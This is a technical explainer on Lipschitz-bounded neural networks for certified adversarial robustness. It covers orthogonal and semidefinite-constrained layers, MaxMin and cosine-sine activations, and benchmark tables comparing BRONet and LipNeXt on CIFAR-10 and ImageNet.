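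Leino and colleagues found that the product was several orders of magnitude larger, and a much looser bound, for networks with ordinary training. But those networks also used ReLU activations, while the GloRo Nets used MinMax (the same pairwise sorting as MaxMin), so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the loss.

On CIFAR-10, the GloRo Net's certified accuracy was 58% at a radius of 0.141. Replacing the product with the largest slope found would raise it to 64%. That slope is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so a tighter global bound could add at most six points. Accuracy under the PGD attack was 69%, and closing the remaining five-point gap would require local bounds or another kind of certificate.

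### Layers that preserve length

We can also fix every layer's norm at 1 before training starts. The product is then always 1, but the network's Lipschitz constant may be smaller. The simplest method, spectral normalization, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. A large random square matrix normalized this way still halves the length of a typical change in its input, so ten such layers shrink it to about a thousandth. The bound of 1 is then as loose as the original product was. This shrinkage also makes it hard for the network to produce large margins, which the certified radius depends on.

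Orthogonal weight matrices prevent misalignment between the linear steps of neighbouring layers. All their singular values are 1, so they preserve the length of every vector and stretch no direction more than another. If the activation also preserves the length of small changes, the Jacobian of a network with square layers is a product of orthogonal matrices and is itself orthogonal. Its spectral norm is then 1 at every input, which equals the product of the layer norms, so the bound is exact. MaxMin preserves length because it only reorders its inputs, and the absolute value does because its slope is always 1 or −1.

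Layers that change the width need more care. A final layer that maps many units to ten scores doesn't reduce the Jacobian's norm if its rows are perpendicular unit vectors. But a network that widens and then narrows can have a Lipschitz constant of 0 even when every layer has norm 1. This happens if one layer maps x to (x, 0) and the next outputs only the second entry.

Gradient descent moves a matrix away from the orthogonal ones, so training needs some way to bring it back or keep it there. Brau and colleagues describe Parseval Networks, a method from 2017 that penalizes the squared Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I. The penalty only brings W close to orthogonal, so its norm can end up slightly above 1. Later methods compute W from freely trainable numbers by a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is the Cayley transform,

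W = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A),

where A satisfies Aᵀ = −A. With A = [0, −t ; t, 0], W rotates the plane by an angle of 2·arctan(t). Training can change t in any way and W remains a rotation.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) claim in *LipNeXt* that a convolution with one channel and circular padding preserves length only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign. Their proof has a gap, and the claim fails for very small images. For example, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves length on an image three pixels wide. But the claim holds for a k × k filter when the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high, which covers normal use.

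Convolutions with several channels allow more freedom. BRONet, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the Fourier transform of each convolution and makes the small matrix at every frequency orthogonal. LipNeXt uses no convolutions and instead shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

LipNeXt also updates its matrices differently, multiplying W at each training step by the exponential of a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. This would keep W exactly orthogonal if the exponential were exact, but Hu and colleagues save time by using only the first few terms of its series. For the smallest updates they stop at I + A + ½A², which can lengthen a vector by up to about 2 parts in 10 million per step. They therefore replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data). They also train in a 16-bit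 number format with between two and three significant digits, which introduces much larger errors. Brau and colleagues warn that whether the bound is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

### Why ReLU loses length

ReLU networks with layer norms of at most 1 have trouble with a very simple function, the absolute value. Take one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ vᵢ · ReLU(uᵢx + bᵢ),

with ‖u‖ ≤ 1 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1, and suppose that f(x) = c|x| on some interval around 0. The slope jumps from −c to c at 0. A unit that switches there can change the slope by at most |uᵢvᵢ|, so

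2c ≤ Σ |uᵢvᵢ| ≤ ‖u‖ · ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The network can reach only half the slope that its bound allows.

Adding layers doesn't fix the problem. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil, Lucas and Grosse showed in 2019 that norm-constrained ReLU networks can't represent the absolute value while preserving the length of the gradient. A layer passes on a change at full length only if its ReLUs are active wherever the change has a nonzero entry. This would have to hold on both sides of 0, so no unit carrying the change could switch there, and the function would be a straight line around 0.

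A MaxMin network, by contrast, can compute |x| with two weight matrices of norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin sorts the entries to give (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2.

### Layers built from semidefinite constraints

A ReLU network can compute the absolute value as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) if we allow layer norms above 1. Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product is 2, although the true constant is 1. LipSDP returns 1 because the two units' changes never have the same sign. A layer built to satisfy LipSDP's inequality can therefore have weight matrices with norms above 1 and still be guaranteed a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

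The Sandwich layer, which Wang and Manchester introduced in 2023, does this. It computes

h ↦ √2 · AᵀΨ · ReLU(√2 · Ψ⁻¹B · h + b),

where Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix and a Cayley transform ensures that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. Take one input and two units, with Ψ = I and b = 0. If A is the column (1, 1)/√2 and B is the column (1, −1)/√2, the condition holds and the layer computes exactly |h|.

Other layers of this type use a residual connection. The convex potential layer (CPL) is

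h ↦ h − (2/‖W‖²) · W · ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The residual layer h − (2/‖W‖²) · W ReLU(Wᵀh + b) has Jacobian I − (2/‖W‖²) · W D Wᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of W D Wᵀ lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, and the layer never increases the distance between two inputs. The usual bound for a residual block adds 1 for the identity and 2 for the other branch, which gives 3 per block and about 43 million for the product over sixteen blocks. With a single unit, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes h − 2·ReLU(h), which equals −|h|.

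The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) has the same form but replaces ‖W‖² with a separate divisor for each unit. Each divisor is the sum of the absolute values in that unit's row of WᵀW, weighted using trainable positive numbers.

Hu and colleagues report that CPL and SLL weights become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. If the columns of W are perpendicular unit vectors, the CPL Jacobian is a reflection whichever ReLUs are active, so it preserves length. Although these layers use ReLU and start from a semidefinite constraint, training therefore seems to make them behave nearly like an orthogonal layer with a length-preserving activation.

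### Cosine and sine activations

Kuang and colleagues keep the plain product as their bound and change the activation. Each hidden value v produces two outputs, cos v and sin v. The squares of their slopes, −sin v and cos v, add up to 1, so the pair preserves the size of every small change in v and no unit can be dead. Each unit also has a trainable scale λ and outputs λ·cos(v/λ) and λ·sin(v/λ), which changes the wavelength but keeps the sum of the squared slopes at 1.

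The next layer computes A·cos v + B·sin v, and the hidden units need no biases, because

w · sin(v + b) = (w sin b) · cos v + (w cos b) · sin v.

This moves the biases into the weight matrices, where they can affect the product. If two sine units receive the same v and their biases make them cancel, the new form combines them into a single pair with coefficients of 0, so the product is also 0.

But the sine activation doesn't make the product tight by itself. If two hidden units have identical incoming weights of 1 and the next layer subtracts one unit's output from the other's, the result is always 0 but the product is 2. The penalty has to remove this kind of excess. Training minimizes the loss plus μ times the product, and every 200 steps it multiplies μ by the ratio of the product to its target.

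They tested this on MNIST, using networks with two hidden layers of 100 units and ten target bounds from 10 to 100. The table shows the training loss in millionths for half of the targets. "Penalized" means the loss included the product.

| Target bound | CPL | Sandwich | Penalized ReLU | Penalized cosine and sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 305 | 440 | 3,300 | 548 |
| 16.7 | 31.6 | 41.7 | 322 | 36.6 |
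| 27.8 | 10.4 | 4.86 | 20.4 | 1.70 |
| 59.9 | 1.33 | 0.194 | 0.181 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.293 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

The cosine and sine network had the lowest loss at seven of the ten targets, and CPL had the lowest at the three strictest. At a target of 10, penalized ReLU had about 11 times the loss of CPL, but at the three loosest targets it did slightly better than Sandwich, a layer designed around LipSDP. A penalty on the product can therefore compete with semidefinite constraints when the required bound isn't too strict.

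These ratios overstate the differences between the methods. A small loss on an image is roughly e^(−margin), so a loss of 0.008 millionths corresponds to a margin of about 18.6 and 0.021 millionths to about 17.7. At the same bound of 100, the certified radius differs by only about 5%. The difference between CPL and penalized ReLU at a target of 10 matters more, with margins of about 8.1 and 5.7. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every target, so the experiment provides little evidence about generalization. The averages for the penalized networks include only steps at which the product met the target.

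Kuang and colleagues don't report a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of these networks, so the evidence that their products are tight is indirect. Their second experiment comes closer to testing tightness. It uses an autoencoder, which compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. If the autoencoder reconstructed the data perfectly, the difference between two nearby images would keep its length, so the network's Lipschitz constant would have to be at least 1. With a bound of 1, any length lost between layers causes reconstruction error.

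On MNIST, the cosine and sine network's training error was 12% below that of principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method, with a code of 8 numbers and 24% below it with 64. Its test error was the lowest at every code size. CPL, SLL and MaxMin only matched PCA, and Sandwich was worse than PCA at every code size. Every neural network learned a norm along with its weights, and its bound of 1 applies in that norm, not in Euclidean distance. Both experiments used small networks on one easy dataset, so they don't show whether the method would work on ImageNet.

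### What the constraint costs

In 2018, Huster, Chiang and Chadha argued that bounds computed layer by layer limit what a network can achieve. According to Leino and colleagues, the three had penalized the weight norms of a two-layer network and got poor results on MNIST. This might be because a small global Lipschitz constant is too restrictive for the task, or because too few networks have a small product of spectral norms.

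Leino and colleagues prove that a global constant can do as well as local ones on any finite set of points. Suppose local constants certify a classifier as robust at radius ε at every point in the set. Two points with different labels must then be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their balls would meet and a shared point would need both labels. A new classifier can give every input the label of the nearest point in the set. Let g(x) be the distance from x to this classifier's boundary, positive for one class and negative for the other. The slope of g never exceeds 1. Each boundary point is equally far from two points with different labels and no closer to any other point in the set, so it is more than ε from the whole set. The global constant of g therefore certifies every point in the set at radius ε.

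The theorem shows that such a function exists, but not that training will produce it or that its labels will be right on new data. Leino and colleagues also concede that the theorem doesn't fully answer Huster's objection, because the product might be loose for the network that computes g.

Results on expressiveness address that second obstacle. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that norm-constrained networks with GroupSort can approximate any Lipschitz function. Their proof measures distance by the largest entry, and it isn't obvious how to transfer it to Euclidean distance. In 2025, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved that residual ReLU networks with a bound of 1 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed region. ReLU's trouble with the absolute value is therefore a problem of networks without residual connections. Both results cover functions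 with one output, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for several outputs.

A bound of 1 can't lower accuracy by itself, because dividing all of a classifier's scores by the product of its layers' spectral norms gives a bound of 1 and leaves every label unchanged. But an ordinarily trained network would then have tiny margins. Brau and colleagues show a ResNet-56 whose margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image falls to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a bound of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

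Training for large margins lowers accuracy on unmodified images. Hu and colleagues trained the same two-billion-parameter architecture twice on ImageNet, with a bound of 1 both times. It reached 57.0% accuracy on unmodified images when trained for a radius of 0.141, and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. Brau and colleagues describe a similar effect from raising the loss's temperature, a number that divides the scores. A higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. We can't tell from these results whether better training could avoid the trade-off.

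### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the results that Hu and colleagues report for BRONet, from 2025, and the largest LipNeXt models, from January 2026. Accuracies are percentages. "Clean" is accuracy on unmodified images, and the last three columns give certified accuracy at each radius. Some networks' training data also included images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 0.141 | 0.282 | 0.424 |
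|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
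| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141 has risen in five years from the GloRo Net's 58% to 82%. Much of this gain comes from additional training data. Generated images added nearly 8 points to BRONet's accuracy, more than LipNeXt's larger size and new design added in either comparison. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy.

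The type of layer has little effect on certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues list seven earlier constructions trained with generated images, and their certified accuracies at 0.141 all lie between 76.4% and 78.3%. One of them, which regularizes the Lipschitz bound during training instead of constraining the layers, reached 78.1%, compared with 78.3% for BRONet's exactly orthogonal layers. Once training accounts for the bound, it seems to matter little whether a penalty or a constraint keeps the product tight.

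On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt improves certified accuracy by 3 points at a radius of 0.141. This holds if LipNeXt and BRONet both train without generated images, but BRONet trained with them comes within half a point of LipNeXt and has about a twentieth of the parameters. The gain is clearer at a radius of 1, where LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images and an earlier network, LiResNet, certifies 14.2%. Even this radius is small for a large image. If every value in a 224 × 224 colour image changes by the same amount, each can change by about two thirds of one brightness step.

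Widening the network raised certified accuracy more than deepening it. On 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, increasing the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a width of 2,048 raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%. When trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, the wider network had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

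The product cannot bound a standard transformer, because ordinary self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. LipsFormer, from 2023, replaces each component with a Lipschitz version. For example, it compares tokens by scaled cosine similarity instead of a dot product, and its normalization layers subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider such designs more useful for stable training than for certification. LipNeXt takes its overall layout from LiResNet. It borrows only the idea of mixing information between positions with a simple operation from recent transformer-like designs, and it does this with its pixel shifts instead of attention.
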